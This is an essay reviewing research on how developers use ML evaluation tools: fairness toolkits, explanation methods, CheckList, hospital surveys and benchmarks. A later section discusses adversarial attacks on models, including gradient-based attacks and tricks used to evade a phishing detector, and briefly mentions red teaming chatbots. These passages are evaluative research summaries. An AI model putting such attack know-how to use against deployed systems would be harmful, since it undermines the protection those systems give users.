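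A developer may test a model and leave this section of the card empty, or fill it in without testing anything. Liang and colleagues quote a card which warns that the model may have inherited the biases of BERT, the older model it was built on. The warning is reasonable, but anyone could write it without testing the model. Detailed cards can also take little time to write. In an experiment, a Hugging Face employee wrote them for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and needed about 40 minutes for each.

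Developers may also overstate how well their models perform. Kadasi and colleagues ran their own tests of the sentiment models and report that about 88% of the developers had done so in their model cards. Model cards are therefore a poor guide to the quality of testing, though they still give a fair idea of what developers think is worth telling users.

### What hospitals report

Surveys can cover organisations that publish neither code nor model cards. The largest set of figures comes from US hospitals, which use models to predict, for example, which patients are likely to deteriorate or return after discharge.

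In its regular survey on information technology, the American Hospital Association asks what proportion of a hospital's predictive AI has been evaluated on data from that hospital or its health system, according to *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*. Local data matter because data distributions differ between hospitals.

Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, give the answers of hospitals that used predictive AI, 1,696 of them in 2023 and 1,587 in 2024:

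| Hospitals that evaluated | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| At least some models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| All or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| At least some models for bias | 73% | 74% |
| All or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| At least some models after introduction | not asked | 79% |
| All or most models after introduction | not asked | 58% |

The share of hospitals that did any testing barely changed in a year, but the share that tested all or most of their models for bias rose by 13 percentage points.

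In a summary of a study by Nong and colleagues, the University of Minnesota states that 61% of hospitals evaluated their models for accuracy and only 44% for bias. The data come from the same 2023 survey that Chang and colleagues used, and both figures are close to the shares they report for "all or most" models. If the figures measure the same thing, the summary makes hospitals look worse by leaving out another 29% that had tested some or a few of their models for bias.

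These rates are high compared with the handful of serious projects on GitHub, but the survey question covers evaluation by any method. A hospital that compares error rates for Black and white patients in a spreadsheet gives the same answer as one that runs a fairness toolkit. Three-quarters of hospitals could therefore be testing for bias while almost none of them use a research tool to do it. Many are also customers checking a supplier's product, since 80% of them used models from the supplier of their electronic health records, while half used models they had developed themselves.

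The answers may also be too favourable. One person, typically the chief information officer, usually answered for the whole hospital, and a senior manager has some reason not to report that the hospital uses untested models on patients. In 2024, only about 3% said that nobody had evaluated the models for accuracy, while 15% did not know. For bias, about 5% said that nobody had, and 21% did not know. Just over half of the hospitals replied that year. Chang and colleagues weighted the results for size, location and other characteristics, but weighting cannot fully correct for hospitals that did not reply because they do little testing.

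Larger hospitals, urban hospitals and members of hospital groups were more likely to test for accuracy and bias. These hospitals usually have more money and staff, which fits the explanation that organisations do not provide the money and staff for the work. They probably also have more people who know how to do it, so a lack of knowledge could also explain why other hospitals test less.

These results are not directly comparable with the Microsoft survey, in which 39.7% of respondents had tried bias and fairness evaluation. The survey figure is a share of people, while these results are shares of hospitals, and a hospital counts as testing if anyone there does. If every product team at a company had ten members and one of them tested for bias, 10% of the people but 100% of the teams would be testing.

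The hospital figures are also going out of date quickly. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier. The most common use, at 73% of hospitals, was software that writes clinical notes from recordings of consultations. The 2024 testing rates do not cover such systems. A hospital can check a predicted readmission against what happened to the patient, but there is no single correct wording against which to check a clinical note.

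### Security testing

Research on security has looked more at practitioners' skills and attention to threats than at how many organisations run tests. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on models, such as altering an input slightly so that the model misreads it. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) describes two earlier interview studies. Kumar and colleagues spoke to 28 organisations and found that most of the machine learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure their systems. Boenisch and colleagues interviewed 72 people and concluded that practitioners knew little about security and privacy threats because they prioritised making the product work.

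People without these skills probably made little use of research tools for simulating attacks. However, both studies predate ChatGPT, and practice has changed in at least one large company, since 48% of the Microsoft respondents had tried red teaming. That figure may be due to easier tests as much as better training, because provoking a chatbot into harmful answers takes less specialist knowledge than many attacks on image classifiers.

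### Laboratories that employ the inventors

Frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most capable models, are the most likely exception to low use. They employ researchers who invent many of the methods, so a developer there may be able to ask a tool's inventor for help or for a version that suits the product. This would solve much of the problem of developers not knowing about tools, and some of the problem of tools not suiting their products. GitHub searches and hospital surveys would miss almost all of this work.

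Anthropic, for example, tested Claude Mythos 5.1 for bias with BBQ, an academic benchmark, and published the scores in the model's system card, the document that a laboratory issues about a new model. But a developer can use a tool without learning much from it. The model showed almost no bias on the test, so the result gave Anthropic no obvious reason to change the model or delay its release.

System cards are also selective, because the laboratory that writes the card chooses which tests to include and benefits from appearing careful. Public code, by contrast, leaves out tests that companies run in private. Better evidence that a tool matters would be a case in which its findings led a laboratory to retrain a model or postpone a release, described in enough detail for outsiders to check. The same standard applies to interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal workings, and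 to automated audits, in which one model probes another for bad behaviour.

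## Do the tools help the developers who use them?

Low use matters little if the tools do not help the people who try them. Several groups of researchers have given people a tool and a model or dataset with possible problems, then recorded what the participants noticed. Most of these experiments lasted two hours or less, and none involved a chatbot.

### Before and after learning a fairness toolkit

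For *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (2023), Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners with two to 15 years of machine learning experience. Eleven had already used Fairlearn and nine AI Fairness 360. The other ten had no practical experience of measuring fairness, so the researchers could observe them before and after teaching them one of the two toolkits.

In the first task, a hospital wanted to know whether machine learning could predict which patients would be readmitted within 30 days. Participants explored the data and described aloud how they would build and evaluate a model, while the interviewers supplied ready-made code. The ten newcomers then took a tutorial and did a similar task for an insurance company, which wanted to predict how much people would use medical services.

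Before the tutorial, the newcomers did not readily think about fairness. Afterwards they discussed whether the model's outputs might be unfair, weighed fairness metrics against accuracy, and suggested ways to reduce unfairness. But Balayn and colleagues found no sign that the toolkits made anyone more or less attentive to other harms, such as the environmental cost of computing or a harmful purpose. In the second task, the insurer wanted the predictions to help it set prices. A toolkit can show whether the model's errors are equally common for men and women, but it cannot determine whether an insurer should charge people more because they are likely to be ill.

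Some of the rise in awareness may have come from the interview itself. No group did both tasks without the tutorial, and the interviewers asked all the newcomers about harms. One participant said the discussion had changed their perspective more than the toolkit had.

Many newcomers also used the toolkit mechanically. They computed every metric it offered without considering what each one meant, and they accepted the model once some arbitrarily chosen metrics reached certain values. More experienced participants did this less often:

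| Experience with fairness | Took the toolkit at face value |
|---|---|
| None | 6 of 10 |
| Some | 4 of 9 |
| Extensive | 2 of 11 |

These groups are small. Even if experience made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one between the top and bottom rows would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

Using a toolkit this way can hide a serious failure. Suppose two groups each have 100 people, 50 of whom are entitled to a welfare benefit. A model grants the benefit to 50 people in each group, so demographic parity is perfect. In the first group, all 50 grants go to entitled people, but in the second only 30 do, so the model refuses 20 entitled people in the second group and none in the first. A developer who checked only demographic parity would conclude that the model was fair.

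Just over half of the participants with fairness experience had such worries about the toolkits. One expected people to misuse fairness metrics as they already misuse precision and recall, two common measures of accuracy, because many do not know the definitions.

### Who questions the toolkit

How participants had learned about fairness seemed to matter at least as much as how long they had worked on it. Seven had been in contact with fairness researchers and three with teams from several disciplines, and all ten chose metrics to suit the case. Half of those who had learned the metrics mainly from code looked at every metric without thinking about what it meant.

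Participants also got different results from courses. One who had learned through realistic cases could identify a number of harms, while four others who mentioned ethics courses that introduced toolkits did not raise a single harm during the interview. Some participants misunderstood good material. Three had read a well-known paper about the energy use of large language models and concluded that energy was a concern only for those models. Others had learned to put data first and did not see that a model's design can also create unfairness. Some newcomers took "bias" to mean only a statistical skew, such as the noise from a particular blood pressure monitor.

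General machine learning experience helped even without training in fairness. Three participants who had never heard of the relevant metric still compared the model's results across groups, which people with some fairness training but little machine learning experience often failed to do. Participants with a background in ethics, industrial design or sociology identified more relevant harms and were more critical of their own work.

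Participants also disagreed about who should look for harms. Some thought developers should, because they know the system best, while others left it to managers, the client or an ethics committee. Many who felt they lacked the knowledge to deal with a harm did nothing about it, but a few looked for research papers. Employers influence these attitudes through the time and support they provide.

Balayn and colleagues say that these interviews cannot establish which of these factors cause the differences. People who already think critically may be the ones who seek out researchers and colleagues from other fields. Still, the results suggest that lack of awareness is not the whole problem. A two-hour session made people aware of a toolkit and willing to use it, but most of the newcomers still could not use it well.

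### Changing the problem to suit the toolkit

For *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng and colleagues watched 11 practitioners try Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 for the first time. All of them had encountered fairness problems at work. Their task was to use records of about 650 pupils at Portuguese secondary schools to build a model that would help teachers decide who needed extra tutoring.

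Seven participants first planned to predict a number, such as a pupil's future grade. Five of them switched to sorting pupils into categories when they saw that the toolkits supported this better. One did so to reuse an example from Fairlearn's documentation. The switch makes the fairness analysis easier, but it can make the model less useful, because a pupil just below the cut-off gets the same label as one far below it. Only two participants objected to letting the software determine the problem.

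This is evidence that the tools fit developers' work poorly, even though the participants kept using them. They changed the task until the tool suited it, so a survey or a search of public code would count them as successful users.

Nine of the 11 assumed that sex was a sensitive feature, and seven of those nine tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring such features. This often fails because a model can infer much of the missing information from other features. For example, if boys and girls at a school tend to choose different subjects, a pupil's choice of subjects partly reveals their sex. None of the seven considered this. They made the mistake while exploring the data, a stage where the toolkits offered little help.

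Most participants copied code from the toolkits' examples. Only one tried to reason through what a particular metric or choice of sensitive feature would imply. These were first attempts in an hour-long session, and developers who used a toolkit for months might become more careful. Deng and colleagues also surveyed practitioners, and 32 of the 39 who answered a question about why they explored a toolkit said they wanted to learn about fairness concepts, which copying a ready-made example does not teach very well.

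### Finding the worst-off group without understanding the metrics

People other than developers can also use such tools. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a fairness dashboard on 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers. The dashboard assessed an algorithm that suggests vacancies to candidates. The researchers had generated 10,000 artificial candidates and built in biases related to age, gender and language fluency, which let them check the participants' answers.

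Participants chose a characteristic and named the group that was worst off. Of the 70, 42 were right, 14 were wrong, and 14 gave unclear answers, typically "gender" when the answer should have been "women". Younger people and those who spent longer on the task were more likely to succeed, but people who understood the metrics better were not significantly more successful.

The dashboard displayed a score for each group, so users could find the worst one without much understanding of the metrics. Understanding matters more for choosing between metrics or explaining a bias, and the participants understood little. Their median score on a test of how the dashboard and its metrics worked was 39.6% before the tasks and 43.2% afterwards. People who said they were already familiar with fairness metrics reported understanding the dashboard much better than the others, but scored barely higher on the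 test.

The participants also misjudged what had helped them. One page showed how characteristics such as gender and work experience were related, so that users could investigate the cause of a bias. Seven people called it the most helpful part of the dashboard, but only two of them had used it for that task. This is a reason to be cautious about surveys of user satisfaction with tools. Everyone in the experiment had the dashboard, so the results cannot show how much it improved on a plain table of results.

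### Explanations and unsuspected faults

A model can rely on a spurious signal, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it, such as the televisions in the room classifier's living rooms. Developers often use explanation methods to find such faults. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether this works when the developer has not been told what to look for.

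They showed 200 people a model that identifies dog breeds. About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model before. Some saw a sound model and others a faulty one that relied on a spurious signal, and the researchers warned only some of them that such signals might be present. Participants saw either the model's predictions alone or the predictions with one of three kinds of explanation:

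- saliency maps;
- concept scores, from a method called TCAV, which estimates how much a concept that the user has chosen, such as stripes, affects the model's answers;
- the training images that had most influenced the prediction.

They then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These are the median ratings:

| Participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
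|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No explanation led participants to reject the faulty model unless they had been warned, and then only those who saw concept scores rejected it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works for people when the signal is unknown.

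The ratings are slightly more favorable to the tools. Among people without a warning, saliency maps and concept scores lowered the median rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3 and left the rating of the sound model at 4, so they raised some doubt about the faulty model specifically. The influential training images lowered both ratings, which suggests that they made people doubtful in general. But a developer who is only undecided about a faulty model may well release it.

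The researchers also compared the explanations directly, without participants. They trained models on X-rays in which a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background revealed the answer. When an X-ray contained the tag, saliency maps usually highlighted it, but they also tended to highlight it for sound models that ignored it. When an X-ray had no tag, the faulty model's maps did not reliably indicate the problem. A developer therefore has to choose an X-ray that contains the signal, which is difficult for someone who does not suspect it. None of the methods could reliably detect the blurred background.

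*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful. It proposes a way to measure how well an explanation method can reveal an unknown spurious signal, and its subtitle suggests that some methods may be effective. However, a person may not notice the necessary information even when an explanation contains it.

### Several explanations in one interface

Developers might do better with several kinds of explanation at once. Balayn tested this in the thesis with 18 developers, six of whom had built at most one computer vision model. As with the room classifier, an intern had left behind a model. This one identified ten bird species, and the developers had an hour to decide whether it was ready for use.

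The model had several planted faults. Every training picture of a Gila woodpecker contained a cactus, so the model had learned to look for cactuses. It also recognised pine grosbeaks by their red colour, although only the males are red, and it confused the yellow females with American goldfinches. The interface combined the model's error counts with saliency maps and a searchable list of the concepts the model used for each species. Another page described how an expert would recognise each bird.

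Participants got one point for identifying a bug and a suitable repair, and half a point for the bug alone. They scored 3.5 on average, and some experienced developers scored up to seven. Their repairs were often specific. Five people suggested adding classes, such as separate ones for male and female grosbeaks. Participants also checked their guesses more often than developers did in the earlier interviews about rooms, although those interviews involved different people and a different task.

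The average may be too favourable because the plotted results leave out three experienced developers who found fewer than two bugs, and because the interviewers brought up four specific failures after participants had explored on their own. The study also had no comparison group using ordinary tools. Some of the least experienced developers found one bug or none because they did not know where to start.

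Participants often overlooked cases in which the model gave the right answer for the wrong reason, such as identifying a woodpecker by the cactus in the picture, because they went straight to the model's errors. They usually thought of this kind of failure only when the interviewer prompted them. One participant decided early on that the model relied too much on colour, looked for pictures that confirmed this, and stopped searching for anything else.

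Most participants also trusted the explanations too readily. Only two of the 18 asked how the interface produced the saliency maps, and nobody considered that the highlighted areas might be partly noise. Some assumed that anything highlighted in a correctly classified picture must be a sensible feature. The most experienced developers mostly kept to saliency maps, which they already knew, so expertise did not make people more willing to try unfamiliar tools.

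### Can people name the group that an algorithm has found?

Slice discovery algorithms leave a person to work out what the pictures in a group have in common. Johnson and colleagues tested this step with 15 computer science students who knew some machine learning. The model's task was to detect objects in photographs, such as aeroplanes, giraffes and broccoli.

Each student saw 12 sets of 20 pictures and, for each set, described a kind of picture on which the model seemed to do badly. The algorithms Domino and PlaneSpot had selected some of the sets. The others were random samples of the model's errors, meant to imitate a developer looking through errors by hand. The researchers then collected new pictures that matched each description and ran the model on them. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower on those pictures than on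 pictures of the same object in general.

| Source of the pictures | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only Domino was significantly better than random errors. This is a success for a research tool over an informal method, but a developer at work could read more than 20 errors and would not have to summarize them in one description. The researchers also left out 44 of the 180 descriptions because they could not find at least 15 matching pictures for each, so the result is weak evidence about rare groups.

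The students could easily be wrong without realising it, because a set of pictures with an obvious common theme looks convincing. Such a theme, which earlier researchers had treated as a sign that an algorithm worked, did not make a student's description more likely to be correct. When at least 15 of the 20 pictures matched the description, it was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all the descriptions based on the two algorithms.

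Suppose, for example, that a model misses 30% of aeroplanes, at dusk and at other times alike. Among 200 pictures of aeroplanes at dusk, it misses 60. An algorithm that looks for similar errors may return 20 of those 60. A developer will reasonably conclude that the model has a problem with dusk, because the algorithm doesn't show the 140 dusk pictures in which the model found the aeroplane. The company might then spend months collecting pictures taken at dusk for no benefit.

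People also interpreted the same pictures differently. Three students saw each set, and for the sets chosen by the algorithms, all three gave equivalent descriptions only 25% of the time. In one such case, all three said the model had trouble with broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the sets, the students gave three different answers.

### More failures found with CheckList

CheckList, the method for writing behavioural tests of language software, has the clearest favourable result. Ribeiro and colleagues recruited 18 people from industry and universities who knew the field, and gave them two hours to test a model that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. Six worked without help. Six received a list of abilities worth testing, such as handling negation or understanding the order of events, with a short description of each. The other six received the same list and software that generates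 many test sentences from a template.

| Average per person | No help | List | List and software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples in each test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Abilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Failures worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

People with the full package found almost three times as many failures worth fixing as people without help. People given only the list showed more than four-fifths of that improvement. Adding the software greatly increased the number of examples but added less than one failure per person. With six people in each group, that difference could be due to chance.

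Participants judged how serious each failure was, which could have inflated the counts. However, someone who had written none of the tests rated the failures again and got nearly identical totals.

Ribeiro and colleagues also spent about five hours with the Microsoft team behind a commercial program that classifies opinions. The team already had its own benchmarks and had fixed many problems that customers reported. It came up with about 30 tests, ran about 20 of them and found many failures it had not known about. The team planned to fix them and said it would use CheckList in future. The setting was unusually favourable because CheckList's inventors helped to write the code and one of them worked at Microsoft. A developer who just downloads the software doesn't get that help or five hours set aside for testing.

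Both experiments date from 2020, and the models are long out of date. Participants without the list did not think of most of the abilities on it, even though they knew the field, and this finding about how people test may last longer.

### Ideas to test and ways to check them

In several of these experiments, people could investigate a problem once it was suggested to them but did not think of it themselves. CheckList's users got suggestions from the list, and people with concept scores got one from the warning. An interviewer's questions had a similar effect on the developers learning a fairness toolkit and on those looking at birds. A fairness toolkit also gives its users something to look for, but only the kinds of unfairness it measures.

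The tools also differ in how easily a user can discover that a suspicion is wrong. Somebody who suspects that a model cannot handle negation can write a CheckList test and see at once whether the model passes. A saliency map or a set of misclassified pictures can suggest a suspicion, but the user needs further evidence to test it. One of Johnson and colleagues' students asked for a way to retrieve other pictures and see how good the description was. Fairness toolkits also give an immediate answer, but it is useful only if the user has chosen a metric that suits the case.

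This explanation is plausible but unproven, because no experiment compared these tools on the same task. CheckList may also have been tested on an easier task. The model its users tested failed many simple tests, so writing more tests was almost certain to reveal more failures. The people examining the faulty dog classifier had to notice one hidden fault, and a list of general abilities might not have helped them find it. None of the experiments followed a failure through to a repair and checked whether the product then harmed fewer people.

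The comparisons with unaided work are evidence that informal methods are not good enough. People without CheckList found fewer than half as many failures worth fixing, and only about a third of the descriptions people based on random errors were correct. These people were new to the model and had no colleagues or customers to ask, so informal methods looked worse than they would in a company. But the Microsoft team knew its model, had colleagues and customers to ask, and used formal benchmarks, and it still found new failures in an afternoon with CheckList.

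Some of the help would take a developer very little effort to use. A list of abilities to test fits on a page. A developer who thinks a model fails on aeroplanes at dusk can collect 40 new pictures of them, whether or not the model gets them right, and compare its accuracy on those with its usual accuracy before paying for more training data.

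## How well do academic evaluations match what practitioners need?

A developer considering a research tool often has little information about it beyond its inventors' published evaluation. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between evaluating whether a model is better than an alternative and evaluating whether it is good enough for a particular use.

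Researchers mostly want to know whether a new learning method beats the old ones, so they compare the methods' scores on a shared dataset. A product team has to decide whether to release one system to one set of users and, if not, what to change. If a new method raises accuracy on a shared collection of room photographs from 91% to 93%, its inventors can publish the result, but a team building a room classifier for blind people still does not know how well the method would work on dark phone pictures.

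### What researchers measure and leave out

Hutchinson and colleagues, who worked at Google, read 200 papers from leading conferences on language processing, computer vision and medical imaging, published between 2017 and 2021. Of these, 195 evaluated a machine learning model. Some papers used both kinds of test data:

| What the evaluation included | Papers (of 195) |
|---|---|
| Test data from the same distribution as the training data | 175 |
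| Test data from a different distribution | 53 |
| A calculation of statistical significance | 31 |
| Error bars or a similar measure of uncertainty | 26 |

The papers rarely gave separate scores for subsets of the data, and none included a fairness analysis. Most also lacked examples of the model's behaviour or any analysis of its errors. A developer who evaluated a model this way would report the 95% in the earlier example and miss the subset with 60%.

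Hutchinson and colleagues identify six assumptions that would make such a narrow evaluation reasonable:

| Assumption | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Only direct consequences matter | Whether people consented to the use of their data |
| The setting does not matter | How staff use the output, or how the system changes later data |
| The input does not matter once the model has answered | Whether a pedestrian the model missed was on the pavement or crossing the road |
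| One scale can measure every effect | Harms of different kinds, which nobody can simply add up |
| All errors are equally bad | The insult in labelling a person as an animal |
| Test data resemble real use | Changes in the data after release |

Someone who made all six assumptions would judge a system only by its accuracy on test data. Most evaluations rely on only some of them. A fairness toolkit, for instance, compares groups and can distinguish kinds of error, but its user still has to assume that the test data resemble real use.

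### Twelve people who measure stereotyping

Hutchinson and colleagues worked out from papers what practitioners would miss. For *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025), Harvey, Sheng and colleagues instead interviewed practitioners. A representational harm occurs when a system demeans a social group, stereotypes it or fails to recognise that it exists. The 12 people they interviewed between June and August 2024 measured such harms as part of their jobs, in products based on language models, such as chatbots and search engines. Six worked for large technology companies, three for AI startups, two for large companies in other industries and one for a nonprofit.

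These practitioners knew about the public measurement instruments (datasets, metrics, benchmarks, tools and rating instructions) and wanted to use them. A lack of awareness therefore cannot be the main reason so few of them used each instrument.

The researchers asked about seven qualities that an instrument might need:

| Quality | Meaning | Effect on the decision to use an instrument |
|---|---|---|
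| Validity | It measures what people think it measures | Decisive |
| Specificity | It suits the system, its use and its setting | Decisive |
| Interpretability | People can understand the result | Considered, but usually later |
| Actionability | People can act on the result | Considered, but usually later |
| Reliability | Similar uses give similar results | A worry, but rarely a reason for rejection |
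| Scalability | It can cope with more work | Rarely mattered, except for checks on live systems |
| Extensibility | People can adapt it to other systems | Nobody reported considering it |

Practitioners noticed some validity problems as soon as they opened the data. One participant examined a dataset meant to measure gender bias in hate speech detectors and found that many of the examples just mentioned gender. Another found nonsensical rows in every public benchmark the team used, which cast doubt on the remaining data. In other cases, the designers had never defined the concept they meant to measure. Stereotypes can be negative, neutral or flattering, so a test that catches insulting ones may miss the claim that some group is naturally good at mathematics.

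Every participant had also rejected instruments because they were not specific enough. One team had to write its own tests because its product was for the workplace and the public tests covered casual conversation.

Surprisingly, practitioners rejected few of these instruments for being unreliable, although that is a well-documented weakness. Harvey and colleagues suggest that practitioners had usually rejected an instrument for other reasons before they considered its reliability. Scalability mattered to teams that wanted to check a live product's answers, because an instrument that calls a language model several times makes the customer wait.

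Participants described similar problems with measures of stereotyping, disinformation, the legality of a text and the quality of translations. They did not have these problems with measures of things anyone can observe directly, such as whether a system prints phone numbers.

### When the test questions are in the training data

Half of the participants were uneasy about using public benchmarks and datasets because of contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes the test questions. The model may then score well because it has learned the answers. Developers of language models rarely disclose their training data, so a team that rents a model usually cannot check for contamination.

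*Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024), an earlier version of the study, reports that some participants found a suitable public benchmark but used it only as inspiration for a private one. A private benchmark is much less likely to be in anyone's training data. But outsiders cannot examine its questions, and the team cannot compare its product's score with those of other products.

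### A score for a workplace assistant

An invented example shows how these problems combine. A company is about to release an assistant that summarises staff performance reviews. The team runs a public benchmark of 2,000 sentence pairs, each with one sentence that fits a stereotype and one that does not. The score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, so 50% means no overall preference. The team's model scores 56% and a rival's scores 62%.

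The researcher can answer the question with this score. A difference of six percentage points across 2,000 pairs is unlikely to be due to chance, so the team's model is less biased on this test than its rival.

The team still cannot tell whether 56% is acceptable. One of Harvey and colleagues' participants said that "you end up with a number" and then have to decide when it becomes a cause for concern. Like overall accuracy, the average may also hide a bad result in one category. If four categories have equal numbers of pairs, 56% could come from 53% for gender, 51% for race, 52% for religion and 68% for age.

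The score also does not show how the assistant treats staff. A model could have no preference between the benchmark's sentences and still summarise the same behaviour as "assertive" in a man and "abrasive" in a woman. If the supplier's next model scores 50%, the team cannot tell whether it has improved or was trained on the benchmark. Like the scores that van der Maden and colleagues' participants could not use, a score of 56% does not indicate what to change.

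A more useful test would be based on the product. The team could take 200 reviews, swap the names and pronouns, have the assistant summarise both versions, and ask people who know the work to look for differences that matter. The team could then read each example they found and discuss whether to delay the release. This is one of CheckList's invariance tests with human judges. It would take longer than running a benchmark, and the company would need permission to use the reviews. The results would also be hard to compare with anyone else's.

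### Useful instruments that nobody uses

Harvey and colleagues distinguish instruments that are not useful from useful ones that practitioners do not use. The stereotype benchmark is not useful to the workplace team, though it may be useful to someone choosing between general-purpose models. An instrument can also suit a team and still go unused. One participant's company had promised not to disclose customers' data, which ruled out some outside tools. Another participant's team could not use a dataset because of its licence and made its own version instead.

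Some employers wanted evaluation to work like ordinary software testing, with a short list of cases that a system must pass before release. A benchmark with thousands of questions does not identify which 30 the system must always pass. A few participants lacked the time to look for existing tools, or had little incentive to measure harmful failures.

The distinction matters because researchers could make an instrument valid, but they cannot give a team more time or change a customer contract.

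In the 2024 version, 11 of the 12 participants mentioned problems with validity and 11 mentioned problems with specificity, while three mentioned licensing or security and two mentioned a lack of time. These counts seem to favour poor fit over organisational obstacles as an explanation for low use, but the interviewers asked about each of the seven qualities by name and then asked only a general question about other problems, so participants had more prompts to criticise the instruments than to criticise their employers. The interviewers also asked about reliability by name, so the prompts do not explain why validity and specificity mattered more.

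The sample is also unusual. Harvey and colleagues emailed 73 strangers and got one interview. They found the rest of their participants mainly through their own contacts and social media. Many people declined because of confidentiality agreements. The researchers think their participants were probably more likely than others to have had trouble with public instruments, and they do not claim to know how common the problems are.

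### Testing methods that lose to more training

Flawed experiments are another reason to distrust an evaluation, besides a mismatch between what researchers and practitioners reasonably want to know. *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 30 papers from leading software engineering venues that proposed ways to test deep learning models. It checked their experiments for ten flaws and found that every paper had failed to deal properly with at least three.

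Twenty-one of the 30 papers did not show that their method improved a model. Many relied on substitute measures, such as the number of errors found. That number is easy to inflate, because anyone who finds one picture that a model misclassifies can make hundreds of nearly identical ones. Another substitute is neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that a set of tests activates. It is based on code coverage in ordinary software testing, which is the share of a program's code that the tests run.

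Of the nine papers that retrained a model, seven tested it on the same pictures they had used to generate the new training data. When Ghamizi and colleagues repeated this mistake with one model, its accuracy appeared to be 95.2% instead of 88.0%.

They also checked whether the testing methods were better than doing something simple. They took six image classifiers and trained each one further, either on its original data or with half of that data replaced. The replacements were pictures chosen by a testing method, or pictures with simple changes to colour and geometry. These are the results for one classifier on ordinary test pictures:

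| Further training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.0% |
| The original training data | 93.5% |
| Simple changes to colour and geometry | 92.3% |
| Pictures chosen by neuron coverage | 86.0% |
| Pictures chosen by DeepGini, which looks for uncertain predictions | 88.6% |

A developer could improve the model more by training for longer than by using DeepGini, but a researcher who compared only the first and last rows would report just that DeepGini improved it. On ordinary pictures, five of the six classifiers were most accurate after training with the original data or the simple changes, and the sixth was most accurate when left unchanged.

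Ghamizi and colleagues also tested resistance to attack, and conclude that adversarial training, which trains a model on deliberately altered pictures, always improves resistance most. In their own results, though, pictures chosen by a testing method did one to two percentage points better than plain adversarial training against the strongest attack for two of the six classifiers.

The experiments used only one dataset of small images, and a method that does not improve a model might still help a person understand its failures. But developers who ignored these methods and just trained their models for longer probably lost very little.

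### Attacks that real attackers do not need

Security researchers have studied attacks that may be rare in practice. In a typical research attack, the attacker computes gradients, which show how a small change to each part of an input would alter the model's output. The attacker then uses them to make a tiny change that causes an error. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for such attacks in a public database of AI incidents and found none.

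The researchers then obtained data from a security company whose deep learning system detects phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the system could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages and passed them to human experts. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small number of the others and found tricks that had been around for decades.

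This evidence would not include the most successful attacks. An attack that worked perfectly would have made the detector confident that the page was safe, so the page would not have been among those 9,000. Incident databases also omit attacks that nobody noticed. Apruzzese and colleagues admit in their slides that they cannot yet prove the claim in their title.

A survey of security papers suggests that research evaluations leave out what a defender needs to know. Of 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 88 were about attacks on machine learning or defences against them. Only three of the 88 gave a cost in money, and none counted the attacker's own labour. Researchers usually measured an attack's efficiency by the number of queries, meaning the number of times the attacker tries an input on the system. In a 2021 competition to fool a phishing detector, the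 winning team needed 320 queries and the third-place team 608. But the third-place team was the first to submit its solution and the winners were the last, so an attacker in a hurry might well prefer the third-place method.

Papers also tended to study a model by itself. Facebook's spam filter has several layers that mix machine learning with other techniques, and few events reach the layer where deep learning is most useful. An attacker has to get past every layer, so a high success rate against one model is little evidence that an attack would beat the whole filter. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues also point out in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that the models researchers study in isolation are usually parts of larger systems.

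A company that gives these attacks low priority may therefore be making a sensible, informed choice. But the evidence is from 2022 and earlier, and most of it concerns spam and phishing rather than chatbots.

### Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind

Researchers can also discover for themselves that a popular method does not help with a practical task. A language model represents each piece of text internally as a long list of numbers, its activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites this list using a few features from a large set it has learned. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept, such as Arabic text or citations in scientific papers. One common version learns by minimising

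$$\lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where $x$ is the original list, $z$ is the features and $\hat{x}$ is the list as rebuilt from them. The first part penalises errors in the rebuilt list, and the second penalises the use of many features. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

For years, researchers mostly judged sparse autoencoders by how accurately they reconstructed their input. This measure doesn't show whether the features they find match the model's real concepts or are useful in practice. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, in a test where the true features were known, autoencoders recovered only 7–9% of them while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data.

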